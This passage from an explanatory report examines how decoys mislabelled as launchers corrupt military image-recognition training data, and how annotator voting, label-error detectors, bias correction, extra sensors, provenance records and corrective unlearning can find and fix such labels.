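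If that assumption holds, the method can handle decoys better than a majority vote. Suppose three analysts each label the 9,000 launchers and 1,000 decoys of the earlier example. They never reject a launcher, but each mistakes a decoy for a launcher 80 per cent of the time. On average, 512 decoys get three "real" votes and 488 get at least one "decoy" vote. With enough data, the method can infer that a single "decoy" vote is decisive, because launchers never receive one. It then mislabels 512 decoys, compared with 896 under a majority vote.

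This advantage disappears if analysts also mistake real launchers for decoys 2 per cent of the time. About 519 launchers then get one "decoy" vote, compared with 384 decoys, so an object with one such vote is more likely to be real, and the method again mislabels 896 decoys. It still produces a useful list of objects to recheck, because 43 per cent of those with exactly one "decoy" vote are decoys, against 10 per cent in the whole dataset.

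Shared errors are worse. Suppose 800 of the decoys fool every analyst and the other 200 fool none. Each analyst still confirms 80 per cent of the decoys, but all three now agree on every object, so the method estimates that all three are perfect annotators. Nobody has published how far analysts' errors on decoys overlap, but the online workers who relabelled CIFAR-10 gave the same wrong answers far more often than chance would explain.

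A large re-annotation project suggests that extra annotators are better at finding missed objects than at correcting wrong classes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) describes how online annotators searched four public sets of photographs again for objects, after which the project collected at least 11 votes on the class of each one. The share of objects missing from the labels fell from 18.6 to 9.3 per cent in Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and from 41.5 to 11.6 per cent in KITTI, a set of street scenes. The share with a clearly wrong class did not fall. It was 1.4 per cent before and 3.0 per cent afterwards in Pascal VOC, and 3.9 and 4.4 per cent in COCO. These differences are within the margin of error, and the project estimated the two rates in different ways, so the votes probably did no harm. Extra annotators may therefore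 help less with decoys, which earlier annotators have seen and misjudged.

### Programs that search for wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so researchers have built programs that pick out the suspicious ones. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021, is among the best known. The developer divides the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, and uses it to predict the classes in the remaining part. The developer repeats this until every picture has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. For each class, the program calculates a threshold equal to the average probability that the models give that class on pictures with that label. If a picture labelled "launcher" reaches the threshold for "decoy", the program lists it as a probable error.

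Separate thresholds let the program adjust for classes on which models are unsure. In the 10,000-object example, a well-trained model gives every decoy a 20 per cent probability of being a decoy. The 200 pictures labelled "decoy" all have this value, so the threshold for that class is 0.2. The 800 mislabelled decoys reach it too, and the program can list all of them. (In practice the probabilities would scatter around 0.2, and perhaps half would pass.)

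This success depends on the same assumption as the corrections of Natarajan and colleagues, that errors are class-dependent, and the assumption fails here too because of the 9,000 lorries. The models give lorries a probability of 1.0 of being "not a launcher", which raises the threshold for that shared label to (9,000 × 1.0 + 200 × 0.2)/9,200, or about 0.98. Decoys still have a probability of 0.2 of being "not a launcher", so the program lists none of them. If the dataset has no entry for things that resemble launchers, the models give decoys a 100 per cent probability of being launchers, and the program has nothing to list.

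Some developers rank pictures by the probability that a model gives to the existing label. Launchers score 1.0 and wrongly labelled decoys score 0.8, while the 200 decoys that analysts recognised score 0.2 and rank as the most suspicious. A program that automatically deletes the lowest-ranked labels would therefore start with correct ones. A person who looked at those 200 decoys, however, would have the best lead in the dataset for finding the mislabelled ones.

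*NoiseRank* (Sharma, Donmez and colleagues, 2020) compares labels with each other instead of with a model's prediction. The program represents each picture as a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. A label becomes less suspicious for every close neighbour that shares it and more suspicious for every one that does not. Around a decoy, four neighbours in five share the wrong label, so the label looks less suspicious. The program chooses an equal number of representative pictures for every class, which might give a rare decoy class more influence than its size would suggest, but only if the dataset has such a class. The program was tested on web pictures of food and clothing with about 20 and 40 per cent of labels wrong, and nobody had introduced those errors deliberately.

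Penquitt and colleagues also tested three published label-error detectors on mistakes that people had actually made, which they found by comparing the old labels with their new ones. As a baseline, they took an ordinary object detector's predictions that conflicted with the old labels and sorted them by the detector's confidence. The table gives each method's F1 score in per cent, which combines the share of flagged items that were errors with the share of errors that the method flagged.

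| Method | Cityscapes | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by confidence | 34 | 44 | 59 | 44 |
| ObjectLab | 30 | 31 | 37 | 26 |
| MetaDetect | 28 | 31 | 24 | 36 |
| Loss inspection | 26 | 19 | 23 | 10 |

The simple baseline performed best on every dataset. Earlier studies had mostly tested detectors on artificial errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that the published methods perform poorly on real ones. Reviewing every conflicting prediction would have caught nearly all the errors, but only 0.4 to 2 per cent of those predictions revealed an error.

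These results are probably optimistic for decoys. Every method in the test relies on a detector disagreeing with a label, and a model trained on deceived labels agrees with them. Only about 2 per cent of the errors in the benchmark were wrong classes, and the rest were missing or badly placed boxes. People identified these errors by looking at the same photographs, so if 11 annotators had all accepted a decoy, its label would have counted as correct.

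### Removing the influence of a suggestion

Part of the problem comes from the model's proposal on the screen and not from the decoy, and that part can be corrected. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, call their method CleverLabel. They model the share of annotators who accept a proposed class as

A = δ + (u − δ) × P,

where P is the share who would have chosen that class without seeing it proposed. The offset δ is the chance of accepting a proposal that nobody would have chosen alone, and u is an upper limit just below 1. With u = 1, this is the formula a + (1 − a)h from the model of the annotation loop, with δ in place of a and P in place of h. Solving it for P gives the correction:

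P = (A − δ)/(u − δ).

CleverLabel then divides the remaining votes among the other classes in proportion to how often the rejecting annotators chose each one. It can also blend in a table of which classes people usually confuse.

The next table shows the average share of votes for the proposed class. The annotators in the "without" column did not know which class was proposed.

| Pictures | Without proposal | With proposal | After correction | Measured by |
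|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% | Schmarje and colleagues |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% | Penquitt and colleagues |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% | Penquitt and colleagues |
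| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% | Penquitt and colleagues |
| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% | Penquitt and colleagues |

The correction moves the labels in the right direction every time, but it removes more than half of the bias in only three of the eight cases. Penquitt and colleagues got the best result for Pascal VOC and kitchen objects from a cruder version, which multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescales the rest. KITTI had no such bias.

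Much depends on δ, which varies widely between datasets. In the user study behind CleverLabel, it was about 10 per cent for CIFAR-10, 22 for turkeys, 36 for mouse bone and 58 for plankton. Schmarje and colleagues suggest that annotators accept less likely proposals when the images are poor. They used 10 per cent as the default because developers will seldom know the true value.

In the loop example, the old model's proposals raised the well-briefed analysts' error rate on decoys from 40 to 58 per cent. With the right offset, 0.3, CleverLabel's correction brings the rate back to about 41 per cent, so most labels are right again and the retrained model stops making the mistake. With the default offset of 0.1, the corrected rate is 54 per cent and the model stays wrong. If the analysts would have accepted 80 per cent of the decoys without the model's proposals, even a perfect correction returns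 80 per cent, because CleverLabel can remove the model's influence on the analysts but not the effect of the opponent's deception. It also needs several votes on each picture, and a decoy that every annotator accepts still has a share of almost 100 per cent after correction.

To set δ, annotators have to label a sample without seeing any proposals. Penquitt and colleagues did this for 1,000 randomly chosen objects in each dataset (and in each of 11 groups of COCO classes), with 11 annotators for every object. They mixed the classes to keep annotators from confirming labels out of habit. Labelling this way took about twice as long per object, so doing it for 5 per cent of a dataset would add about 5 per cent to the labelling time.

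A military programme could test whether its model is influencing analysts by having them label a random sample of objects without seeing the model's proposals. If analysts give the proposed label to 58 per cent of a group of objects when the proposal is on screen and 40 per cent when it isn't, the model is probably influencing them. The comparison needs enough objects of the right kind, and a random sample of 1,000 objects contains on average only one example of a decoy that makes up a thousandth of the dataset.

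The unaided labels also improve the training data, though slowly. In the loop example, analysts would have to label more than 44 per cent of the decoys without a proposal for most labels to be right. If they labelled only 5 per cent that way, the developer would have to count each of those labels about 16 times to get the same effect.

### Evidence from outside the picture

Analysts can catch a decoy that looks right in a photograph by using a different kind of sensor. The Air Force Research Laboratory combines visible-light, infrared, radar and hyperspectral imagery (which splits light into many narrow bands) in its target recognition research. It says the combination reduces false alarms from decoys, but doesn't say by how much. It also reports an experiment with simulated pictures, in which infrared made up for poor visible-light pictures at night, and visible light made up for infrared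 in the early morning, when targets blend into their background. The experiment supports the idea that sensors fail in different conditions, but it didn't test them against an opponent who had prepared for both sensors.

Suppose that analysts label an object "real" only if both the photograph and the second sensor support it. Photographs fool them for 80 per cent of the decoys, and the second sensor does so for a share s. If the two fail independently, 0.8 × s of the decoys keep the wrong label, which is below half when s is below 62.5 per cent. If every decoy that fools the second sensor also fools the camera, s must be below 50 per cent for the same result. The inflatable decoys already on sale are meant to keep s high. Under this rule, any real launcher that the second sensor misses also loses its label.

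The developer can also check labels against objects whose identity is known from wreckage, capture or a site visit, and even a small set of these is useful. If analysts had labelled 20 of 25 proven decoys as real, the developer could be fairly sure that they mislabel more than half of such decoys, because an error rate of one half would produce 20 or more errors only about one time in 500. The same 25 decoys can serve as a separate test of a model. A model that labels every decoy as a launcher would score zero on them, however well it did on the full test set.

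To find 25 decoys, inspectors would need about 250 random visits if a tenth of the objects in a dataset are decoys, and about 2,500 if a hundredth are. The Kosovo team made 429 visits, all after the fighting had ended. Inspectors will also favour places near roads and on the friendly side of the front, so the decoys they can reach may differ from the ones that matter.

Civilian datasets often have verified subsets too. Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures, has about 32,000 verified labels. A careful second look at the same picture is usually enough to verify a clothing label, but not to identify a decoy.

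### A place to put a decoy

The dataset needs a place to record whatever evidence turns up. A decoy class lets an analyst who recognises a decoy keep the picture as a counterexample, and earlier examples showed how much depends on having those 200 labels. An "unknown" option is easier to add but helps less. In Penquitt and colleagues' project, annotators could answer "can't solve", and objects that drew this answer went to more people. That directs extra effort to blurred or half-hidden objects, but a convincing decoy looks clear and would get its 11 votes without delay. If 300 of the 800 mistaken "real" labels became "unknown", 500 "real" labels would remain against 200 "decoy" labels, and the model would still learn the wrong answer.

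In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to name ten types of target in radar images and to reject all other objects, called "confusers". Three types of confuser were in the training data under the label −1, and the rest appeared only in the test.

Just before its answer, each network reduces the image to a list of 128 numbers. Training penalises the network if the length of that list (the square root of the sum of squares) is below 50 for a target or above zero for a confuser. In use, the system rejects an image if this length is too small. The table compares one network with the average of 25. AUROC is the chance that a random target scores higher than a random confuser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

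| Training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated and 250 real | 25 | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

The system could therefore rank unfamiliar vehicles below known targets quite reliably. Setting a cut-off was harder, and accuracy with rejection stayed well below accuracy on targets alone, mainly because the system labeled many confusers as one of two particular targets.

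The confusers were real vehicles of other types, not objects made to imitate the ten targets, so a good decoy should be harder to reject. The labels were also correct. If analysts had labelled a decoy as a target, the same training would have stretched the decoy's list of numbers towards 50 and taught the network to accept it. Simulated images don't need analysts to label them, because whoever generates an image knows what it shows. A developer who has captured one decoy could simulate it from many angles under the right label, though in Flynn and colleagues' results a network does badly on simulated images alone.

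### Records, signatures and accreditation

Government guidance on training data mostly concerns tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, has an audience that includes defence contractors and owners of national security systems. It recommends tracking where data come from and logging their path through a system in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can secretly change old entries. It also recommends that whoever revises a piece of data sign the revision.

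These measures would not keep out the false label on the decoy in the clearing, because an honest analyst made it, a known satellite took the picture, and every signature would be valid. The guidance acknowledges that content credentials, which are signed information about a file's origin and edits, cannot alone show whether the content is "true". It also tells buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset is free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier could sign that in good faith for a collection full of unrecognised decoys.

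Provenance records become useful when someone learns that an object was a decoy or a damage report was false. Besides a signature, each label should therefore record the identity of the physical object, the sensor and date, the analyst's stated confidence, and any evidence beyond the image. It should also record whether a model proposed the class, which version of the model did so, and whether the annotator saw the proposal. Confidence is the least useful of these against a good decoy, because the analyst may have been certain. The field for other evidence is more useful, because a developer could find every launcher label that depends on a single image and have those checked with another sensor.

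The NSA also advises repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. That would cover labels from model-assisted annotation, as long as the verifiers have more evidence than the analysts had.

Accreditation could make such records a condition of use. NGA (2024) announced a pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), and promised a standard framework for evaluation and risk management. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agency wanted to set a new government standard for the robustness and reliability of computer vision models. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reported that by May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to a 90-day process to validate their algorithms, and that firms with accredited models could have an advantage when competing for contracts.

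That gives companies a reason to answer accreditors' questions. Accreditors could usefully ask what share of the test labels rests on evidence other than the image, and how the model scores on proven decoys alone.

### When the truth comes late

Suppose troops overrun the clearing a year later and find that the launcher is wooden. The developer first has to trace the label. If each record identifies the individual object it shows, one search finds all eleven pictures, along with the cropped and mirrored copies made for training. NSA's guidance makes this easier by recommending that developers store each lasting alteration as a new entry and document the changes. The developer then has to check the models, because any model trained on the pictures may have mislabelled other decoys of the same make, and later models may have been trained on those labels.

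The test set needs correcting before anyone retrains. Otherwise the repaired model will score worse than the faulty one, and the developer may discard it.

Developers can then delete the wrong labels or replace them with correct ones. Replacing a label has a much larger effect, because it removes a vote from the majority and adds one to the minority, while deleting it only removes the vote. The table shows how many wrong labels developers must find in each of the earlier examples before a retrained model learns the right answer.

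| Labels on decoys | Wrong | Right | To delete | To relabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' labels only | 800 | 200 | 601 (75%) | 301 (38%) |
| Analysts' labels and the model's own | 5,800 | 200 | 5,601 (97%) | 2,801 (48%) |
| No decoys recorded as decoys | 800 | 0 | deletion is not enough | 401 (50%) |

In the bottom row, deleting all 800 labels leaves the model with no pictures of the decoy. It would probably still classify the next decoy as a launcher, because launchers are the objects in the dataset that look most like it.

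The middle row shows why it helps to record which labels came from a model. A developer with that record can discard all 50,000 of the model's labels in one step, including 45,000 correct ones, and then has to relabel only 301 pictures instead of 2,801.

The developer will usually know of only some of the wrong labels. Computer scientists call the task of removing the influence of all of them anyway "corrective unlearning". In ordinary machine unlearning, such as when a person withdraws consent for the use of their photographs, the developer knows exactly which data to remove, and the ideal result is a model retrained without them. Retraining may not correct the model when the list is incomplete. If a dataset has 800 wrong labels and 200 correct ones, and the developer removes 200 of the wrong labels and retrains, the remaining 600 still outnumber the correct ones and the new model repeats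 the mistake.

Corrective methods have to generalise from the known mislabelled examples. One approach finds the parameters in the trained network that matter much more for them than for the rest of the data, and weakens those parameters. This could work for decoys if the network has learned the odd proportions of a decoy's cab as a separate feature. If the sensor records no difference between the decoy and a real launcher, the network has no such feature to weaken, and the procedure would also damage its recognition of real launchers.

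The known decoys can also guide a search of the dataset, which may be the more dependable use of them. Suppose the developer trains a small classifier to tell the 200 known decoys from proven launchers and runs it on everything labelled "launcher". If it finds 90 per cent of the other 600 decoys and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,000 launchers, people must review 720 pictures, 540 of which show decoys. Reviewers who now know what an odd cab means can relabel those, leaving 60 wrong labels and 940 correct ones.

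Other holders of the data need the same correction. A company that sold the footage would have to tell its buyers which frames to relabel, and the buyers would have to know which of their models were trained on those frames. Partners who train models on a platform such as Avengers Labs depend on the platform's owner to correct the labels and tell them it has done so.
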